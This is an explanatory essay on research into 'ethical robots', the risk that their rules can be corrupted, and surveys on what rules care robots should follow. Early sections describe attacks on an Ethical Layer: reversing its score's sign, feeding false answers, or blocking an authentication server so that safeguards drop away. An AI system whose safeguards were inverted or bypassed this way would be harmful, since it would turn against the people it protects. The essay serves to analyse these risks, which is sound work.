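The two versions of the paper also differ on what should happen if the server check fails. In the 2016 version the whole robot shuts down, while in the 2018 version it loses only its ethical safeguards and keeps running as an ordinary robot. Stopping completely could be dangerous for a car in traffic, but under the 2018 proposal an attacker might be able to remove the safeguards just by blocking the connection to the server.

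Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot guarantee the security of ethical robots and that regulation and legislation are also needed. They regard robots as tools, so people are always responsible for how robots behave, whether or not the robots have explicit ethics. At the time, proposals for governing robotics had not led to any binding code of conduct, though existing laws on weapons and product liability covered some cases.

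### From governance to doubt

In the 2016 abstract, Vanderelst and Winfield describe themselves as "advocating for ethical robots". They call for governance backed by legislation and warn that without it, ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse instead of reducing it. Later in the same version, they describe ethical robots as a pragmatic way to protect people in care and to ensure that driverless cars make ethical decisions.

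By 2018 they were citing driverless cars as an example of where not to use ethical robots. They conclude that "even with strong ethical governance", the risk of someone compromising a robot's ethics is great enough to raise serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into real-world safety-critical robots. This still leaves room for laboratory research and for robots that could do little damage.

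The 2016 version is mainly about unscrupulous designers and mentions hackers only in passing. The 2018 version adds the risk of adjustable settings and discusses hacking at length. Its stronger conclusion rests on these additions rather than on new data, since the experiment had not changed.

Winfield has publicly described how his views changed. He once wrote in an introductory book on robotics that robots cannot be ethical, but by the time of Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013) he thought engineers should try to build ethical ones. He already wondered whether this would open a Pandora's box, but his worry then was that people might feel such robots deserved rights. In 2014 a BBC interviewer asked him whether being able to build an ethical robot meant he could also build an unethical one. He knew that it did, but not how easy it would be.

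In August 2016, even after the shell game experiment, Winfield wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. He thought the solution was to make their ethics impossible to hack, for example with an authentication server. In February 2018, a week after Vanderelst presented the revised paper in New Orleans, Winfield wrote that he was now "not so sure" of this view in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*.

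Winfield still had doubts in June 2025, when he gave a talk that he published as *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025). In it, he notes that no ethical robots are in real-world use yet and that any are unlikely to be for some years. Vanderelst co-wrote the conclusions of both versions of the paper, but this account of changing sides comes only from Winfield.

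### How much depends on the design

The change is easy because the Ethical Layer scores each outcome with a single number and picks the outcome with the highest score. Reversing the sign of the score therefore reverses the robot's preferences. The score in this experiment was also simpler than in 2017, when the desirability value combined the human's safety with obedience and the robot's own safety. Reversing the sign of that value would also have rewarded the robot for ignoring orders and putting itself in danger. To avoid this, an attacker would have had to write a new score instead of just adding a minus sign.

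The ethical robot also had to be told which button was correct, which gave an attacker another weak point besides the scoring rule. If someone had given it the wrong answer, it would have directed the proxy human to the wrong button, just as the aggressive robot did, even with its ethical rules unchanged. Winfield acknowledges in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues that people might similarly trick an ethical robot into misbehaving.

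Other designs do not rely on a single score. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that training machines with numerical rewards tends to favour consequentialism. It proposes a separate ethics module that works from reasons about what the machine ought to do. Such a module may have no single number to reverse, but someone with access could still change the reasons.

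The strongest part of the 2018 argument is that keeping the rules in one place makes them easier to corrupt. A year earlier, Vanderelst and Winfield had praised this feature because engineers can inspect a separate Ethical Layer and formally verify what it does. Winfield now calls the few lines of code that hold the rules "a single point of vulnerability". Engineers could instead spread the ethical functions throughout the robot's controller, which the 2017 paper suggests is closer to how human brains work. An attacker would then have no single line to reverse, but engineers would find it much harder to tell whether the robot was following its rules or whether someone had tampered with them. The 2018 paper does not compare these two effects.

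Engineers have continued to build separate ethical controls. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) presents one for robots that handle objects. It combines a learned estimate of ethical risk with explicit rules about obligations, and it can override the robot. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes another design, which keeps ethical reasoning separate from the pursuit of goals so that people can understand and challenge its decisions. It also proposes a running measure of how far a system's behaviour has strayed from what is acceptable, which people could audit in real time. This measure might reveal that someone had reversed a robot's rules, unless the attacker had also changed the standard it uses.

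The experiment also lacked a comparison with a robot that models people but has no explicit ethics. Such robots may be just as easy to corrupt. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk to avoid them. If its planning software penalizes predicted collisions, reversing that penalty would make the car aim for people. A nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting them could use the same estimate to cause pain. The argument about shared abilities therefore applies to any robot that predicts what will happen to people and ranks its actions accordingly, whether or not anyone calls the ranking ethical.

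The remaining claim is that explicit ethical rules are easier to find and change than the goals of an ordinary robot. This is plausible, but Vanderelst and Winfield did not test it. They showed how small the change to the code could be, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to gain access. In 2019 Winfield gave a different reason for considering ethical robots unusually vulnerable, which was that compromising their rules would be so dangerous. But the danger depends largely on what the robot can physically do. A hacked car, for example, can kill people whether or not it has an Ethical Layer.

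### Research and real-world use

Several of Winfield's co-authors on the 2019 paper are less worried about misuse, though they were responding to other critics of machine ethics, not to the shell game experiment. Erica Neely points out that people can misuse almost any object. Someone could drop a heavy object out of a window onto a passer-by, but nobody concludes that all objects should be light. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a robot that nobody can misuse, but it is less effective against Vanderelst and Winfield, who argue that an ethical robot adds a new and especially convenient way to cause harm.

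Poulsen argues that the possibility of deliberate misuse is not a good reason to stop research. Vanderelst and Winfield do not ask for research to stop, and Winfield defends the work in the same paper as a way to learn what a machine needs in order to behave ethically. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) also accepted that people could build AI systems to behave unethically, or induce them to do so, but still supported work on machine ethics.

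Michael and Susan Anderson raise a harder problem for the 2018 conclusion by arguing that machines will act without ethical constraints unless people insist on building them in. Leaving out the ethics can also allow harm. Without the Ethical Layer, nothing in the earlier Bristol experiments would have made the robot stop the proxy human from walking into danger. Whether a car or a care robot is safer with such a layer depends on how much harm the layer would prevent in normal use and how much an attacker could cause by corrupting it. Vanderelst and Winfield estimate neither, so their conclusion is a judgement about how bad the worst case could be.

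Poulsen supports ethical robots in care but favours a similar restriction for surgical robots. He would not give them the freedom to make ethical decisions, because these could interfere with the operation and injure the patient even if nobody had tampered with the robot.

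## Asking the public which rules robots should follow

Vanderelst and Winfield took the rules for their Bristol robot from Asimov and left open which rules a real robot should have. Since 2016 Vanderelst has worked on that question with Jurgen Willems, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Hamburg, who later moved to the Vienna University of Economics and Business. They call the question rule selection.

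Vanderelst and Willems first set out their position in Robohub's *Survey* (2016), two months after Vanderelst and Winfield had warned that ethical robots are easy to corrupt. Engineers were making progress on ways to enforce rules, such as the Ethical Layer, but nobody had a satisfactory way to choose the rules. Vanderelst and Willems proposed asking the people concerned, including patients, their families and health professionals. They thought academics, engineers and lawmakers had dominated the discussion, even though care robots will fail if users reject them. In a survey of 27 European countries, more than half of respondents wanted to ban robots from providing care, and almost 90 per cent were uncomfortable with robots looking after children or elderly people.

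### The case against theory and training data

Vanderelst and Willems make the fuller argument in *Can We Agree on What Robots Should be Allowed to Do?* (2020), where they consider two other ways of finding rules. One is to derive them from an existing moral framework, as researchers had tried with utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Vanderelst and Willems object that the resulting rules tend to be too vague to program, inconsistent, or too demanding to compute. People also disagree about which framework to choose.

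The other way is to let a machine learn the rules from examples. This avoids choosing a framework, but the machine picks up any biases and gaps in its training data. Often neither users nor developers can tell how it reached a decision, so people have less control over it.

Developers can use a survey to ask about one robot in one situation and get an answer specific enough to program. People judge the robot's behaviour directly, and anyone can read the resulting rules and challenge them. Vanderelst and Willems add that human norms arise in much the same way, as trade-offs that a large group comes to accept.

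A survey does not fully avoid either problem. Respondents have biases, just as training data do, although a biased rule is easier to spot when it is written out. The developer also still has to make ethical choices about whose answers count and how large a majority is enough.

### Annie refuses her medicine

Vanderelst and Willems tried out their method by acting as developers who need rules for a care robot. Their imaginary patient, Annie, will not take the medicine her doctor has prescribed. If the robot lets her refuse, her health may suffer. If it pressures her or tells someone else, it may violate her autonomy or privacy.

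Vanderelst and Willems listed 12 things the robot could do, six relating to privacy and six to autonomy. The privacy actions ranged from doing nothing, to recording the refusal, to informing others, such as a trusted person or the doctor. The autonomy actions ranged from accepting the refusal, to repeating the request, to physically restraining Annie. They chose actions that robots could carry out, at least in principle. For example, a robot connected to household appliances could cut off a patient's entertainment.

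They also varied what would happen to Annie without the medicine, using eight non-fatal conditions that included severe neck pain, severe depression and acute schizophrenia. Each condition has a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (a state equivalent to death), which other researchers had derived from web surveys in four European countries. The weights for the eight conditions ranged from 0.003 to 0.778. Respondents read a plain description of each condition.

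Vanderelst and Willems recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept 223 of the 304 people who finished the questionnaire, excluding those who failed a control question, seemed to be outside the United States or shared an internet address with another respondent.

Respondents first ranked the six actions in each list by how badly they violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. Vanderelst and Willems measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which for six actions is:

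W = Σ (r̄ᵢ − 3.5)² / 17.5

Here r̄ᵢ is the average rank of action i, and 3.5 is the midpoint of the ranks 1 to 6. If everyone gives the same order, the average ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, their squared differences from 3.5 add up to 17.5, and W is 1. If people rank at random, every average is close to 3.5 and W is close to 0. W was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. With this many respondents, W is almost the same as the average rank correlation between pairs of respondents, so any two people tended to agree only loosely about privacy and more closely about autonomy.

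Respondents then went through the eight conditions and marked which of the 12 actions they considered permissible in each. They permitted more when the condition was worse, and they were more willing to permit violations of privacy than of autonomy. In about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75 per cent of respondents gave the same answer. Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from the results:

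1. The robot should always repeat its request that the patient take the medicine.
2. It should never restrain a patient.
3. If the patient has acute schizophrenia, it should always take some action.
4. If the condition is severe, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. If the condition is less severe, it should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

The first rule reflects the respondents' view that repeating a request does not violate autonomy, which some machine ethicists had disputed. The rules leave a lot undecided. Respondents disagreed about minor violations of privacy when the condition was mild. For the most severe conditions, they disagreed about the most invasive violations of privacy and about which limits on autonomy were acceptable. The five rules forbid a robot to hold a severely depressed patient down, but they don't establish whether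 it may switch off the television until the patient takes the medicine.

### How much agreement is enough

In 2016, before the outcome was known, Vanderelst and Willems said that if most respondents agreed, it might be possible to design a robot whose ethical behaviour people could accept. Widely varying answers would show that "what is ethical behaviour is a matter of opinion", and users might then have to adjust their robots substantially before using them.

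The results fell between the two, and the announcement had given no threshold. In 2020 Vanderelst and Willems described the agreement as mediocre in both parts of the survey but still called the method promising. They treated the disputed cases as a reason to ask more detailed questions. This reading is generous by the 2016 test, since they had been looking for rules that almost everyone accepts, and 75 per cent is well short of that. On a yes-or-no question, the larger side is always at least 50 per cent, so 75 per cent is only halfway between an even split and unanimity.

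The 2016 test was flawed because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Letting users adjust the robot would also have created the kind of ethics settings that Vanderelst and Winfield had come to see as a security risk by 2018.

Agreement did not improve when Vanderelst and Willems analysed the answers according to each respondent's own ranking of how invasive the actions were, so differing views of invasiveness do not seem to explain the disagreement. They suspect that the scenario gave too little detail, so respondents pictured different robots and circumstances. They expect people to agree more about a real robot in a specific setting, and point out that people are often hostile to care robots in general surveys but mostly positive about ones they have used. However, this evidence is about whether people like robots, and people who all like a robot could still disagree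 about whether it should call the doctor.

### Whose opinion, and what it can justify

The study tested the method on a convenience sample rather than the groups that Vanderelst and Willems say developers should consult. The respondents had a median age of 34, and only a few worked in health care. Vanderelst and Willems note that other researchers had used Mechanical Turk to study ethical decisions, and present their survey as an exploratory exercise. That is a fair defence of a trial run, but this sample does not justify programming the five rules into a robot for elderly patients. In a large experiment on nursing-home care, people who already depended on care had substantially different views of care robots from people who did not.

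Other researchers have since asked caregivers directly. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) reports an online survey of caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with mobility. The researchers asked whether caregivers accepted each type of robot and which ethical considerations mattered to them.

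A better sample would still leave the philosophical objection that people can accept something wrong. A majority might approve of a robot that tells a patient's children every time the patient refuses treatment. Vanderelst and Willems answer that what a social group considers acceptable sets the ethical limits for anyone in it, human or robot. On that view, there is no further question of whether the group is right. Many philosophers would reject this, and so would a patient who believes that the right to refuse treatment does not depend on a vote. A more modest version of the argument survives the objection. Developers can use surveys to learn which behaviour users will tolerate, and lawyers and ethicists can then rule out anything that violates a patient's rights.

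### Do people judge a robot as they would a nurse?

If people hold robots to the same standards as human carers, developers could start from the rules that nurses already follow and may not need a new survey for every robot. Vanderelst and Willems worked with Corinne Jorgenson of the University of Cincinnati and Ali Ozkes, now at SKEMA Business School in France, to examine whether people do. They call the idea ethical equivalence, the hypothesis that people judge an action the same way whether a robot or a human performs it. Much of the work in machine ethics assumes this.

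In 2023, the four researchers published a series of surveys comparing what people considered acceptable and ethical for robots and for human caregivers. They ran four of the studies at Cincinnati and two at Hamburg, with different samples and methods. They found little evidence that the standards differed and concluded that developers could model the norms for robots on the norms for people. This conclusion is stronger than the result supports, because a survey can fail to detect a difference that exists. To show that the standards are equivalent, researchers need evidence that any difference is small.

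The follow-up came closer to doing that. In *Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent* (2025, online November 2024), Jorgenson, Willems and colleagues partly repeated the earlier work in two online experiments. They also reanalysed data from Hidalgo's book *How Humans Judge Machines*, whose experiments randomly assigned 5,904 people to judge either a human or a machine. People generally rated a robot's action as less ethical than the same action by a human. The differences were minor and depended on the scenario, so Jorgenson and her co-authors concluded that people treat the two as nearly equivalent.

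They infer that developers can derive rules for robots from the frameworks and guidelines that already regulate human behaviour. This gives surveys a smaller role than they had in 2020, when Vanderelst and Willems wanted to use them to find the rules. The two positions are compatible if a nursing code counts as a compromise society has already reached, but a code written for nurses may be no easier to program than a moral theory.

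César Hidalgo put more weight on the differences in the *Scientific American* article *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. Both readings can be true, since a small average difference can hide a large one in a particular scenario, which a developer would need to know about. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes earlier findings directly relevant to Annie's case. People accepted a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but not a machine's, even when the circumstances and consequences were identical. They allowed both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. If these findings hold, a robot that copied everything a nurse may do would sometimes go further than people want. The 2020 survey does not test this, because respondents judged only a robot and never a nurse who restrained Annie.

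How researchers phrase the question also matters. *Ethics 4.0* (2023) describes an independent experiment in which a human or robot carer responded to a patient who refused medication. Participants judged the carer more favourably for respecting the refusal, but saw that carer as less competent and less trustworthy than one who overrode the patient for the patient's own good. Asking people which behaviour is morally acceptable could therefore lead a developer to a different rule than asking which carer they would trust. Participants also held the human more responsible than the robot and saw the human as warmer.

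Vanderelst's group found a larger gap in work it presented in October 2024. In *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure*, Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues asked 300 people, recruited to be representative of the United States, about an elderly patient called Robert. A nurse or a virtual assistant takes Robert's medical history and then acts on it, by seeking outside help for suspected abuse or a risk of suicide, or by reporting a contagious illness. Each participant rated the nurse and the assistant in turn. The assistant scored 0.98 points lower on a seven-point ethical scale. The gap between the best-rated and worst-rated of the three actions was slightly smaller, at 0.90 points, so the ratings depended about as much on who acted as on which action they took.

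This difference looks too large to call near equivalence, but the scale measured more than the ethics of the action. The researchers averaged answers to nine questions, including whether participants liked the nurse or assistant, would hire them and thought they deserved promotion. People may not want to promote a piece of software. Participants also rated the two one after the other, which encouraged them to compare, whereas each of Hidalgo's participants judged only humans or only machines.

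### Robots in public services and patients' secrets

Vanderelst and Willems have also applied this kind of research outside care. With Lisa Schmidthuber and others, they published a study in 2022 on how a robot's design and actions affect the ethics of robotic public services. In 2023, they published a paper with another group on how people judge police violence that follows advice from an AI robot.

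The other experiments in the 2024 paper on virtual assistants examined a possible ethical reason to use them. Patients often hide things from doctors because they fear being judged. Jorgenson and colleagues argue that if patients were more open with a virtual assistant, health services could have a duty to use one.

They asked Cincinnati undergraduates to imagine giving their medical history. In the first experiment, 113 students were least comfortable discussing their social history, which included sex and drug use. In the second, 77 students generally preferred a doctor to a virtual assistant, but showed no significant preference when discussing social history. Most answers strongly favoured either the doctor or the assistant, a split that the averages did not show.

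In the third, 144 students said how truthful they would be. They expected to be 0.26 points less truthful with the assistant, a small gap compared with the 1.36 points between their answers on allergies and on sexual history. For sexual history alone, they expected to be slightly more truthful with the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In an earlier experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, by contrast, people who believed that a virtual interviewer was fully automatic were more willing to disclose information than people who believed a human was controlling it. Jorgenson and her co-authors reply that the effect was small and that talking to a hidden person through an animated figure may be especially awkward. They also suggest that a machine would not help much because patients know it will pass their answers on to a doctor.

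The researchers conclude that the net ethical impact of virtual assistants in health care is likely to be negative. Their data support only part of this. The students reported what they thought they would do, not what they did, and the researchers weighed these answers against ethical risks that they took from other people's work and did not measure themselves.
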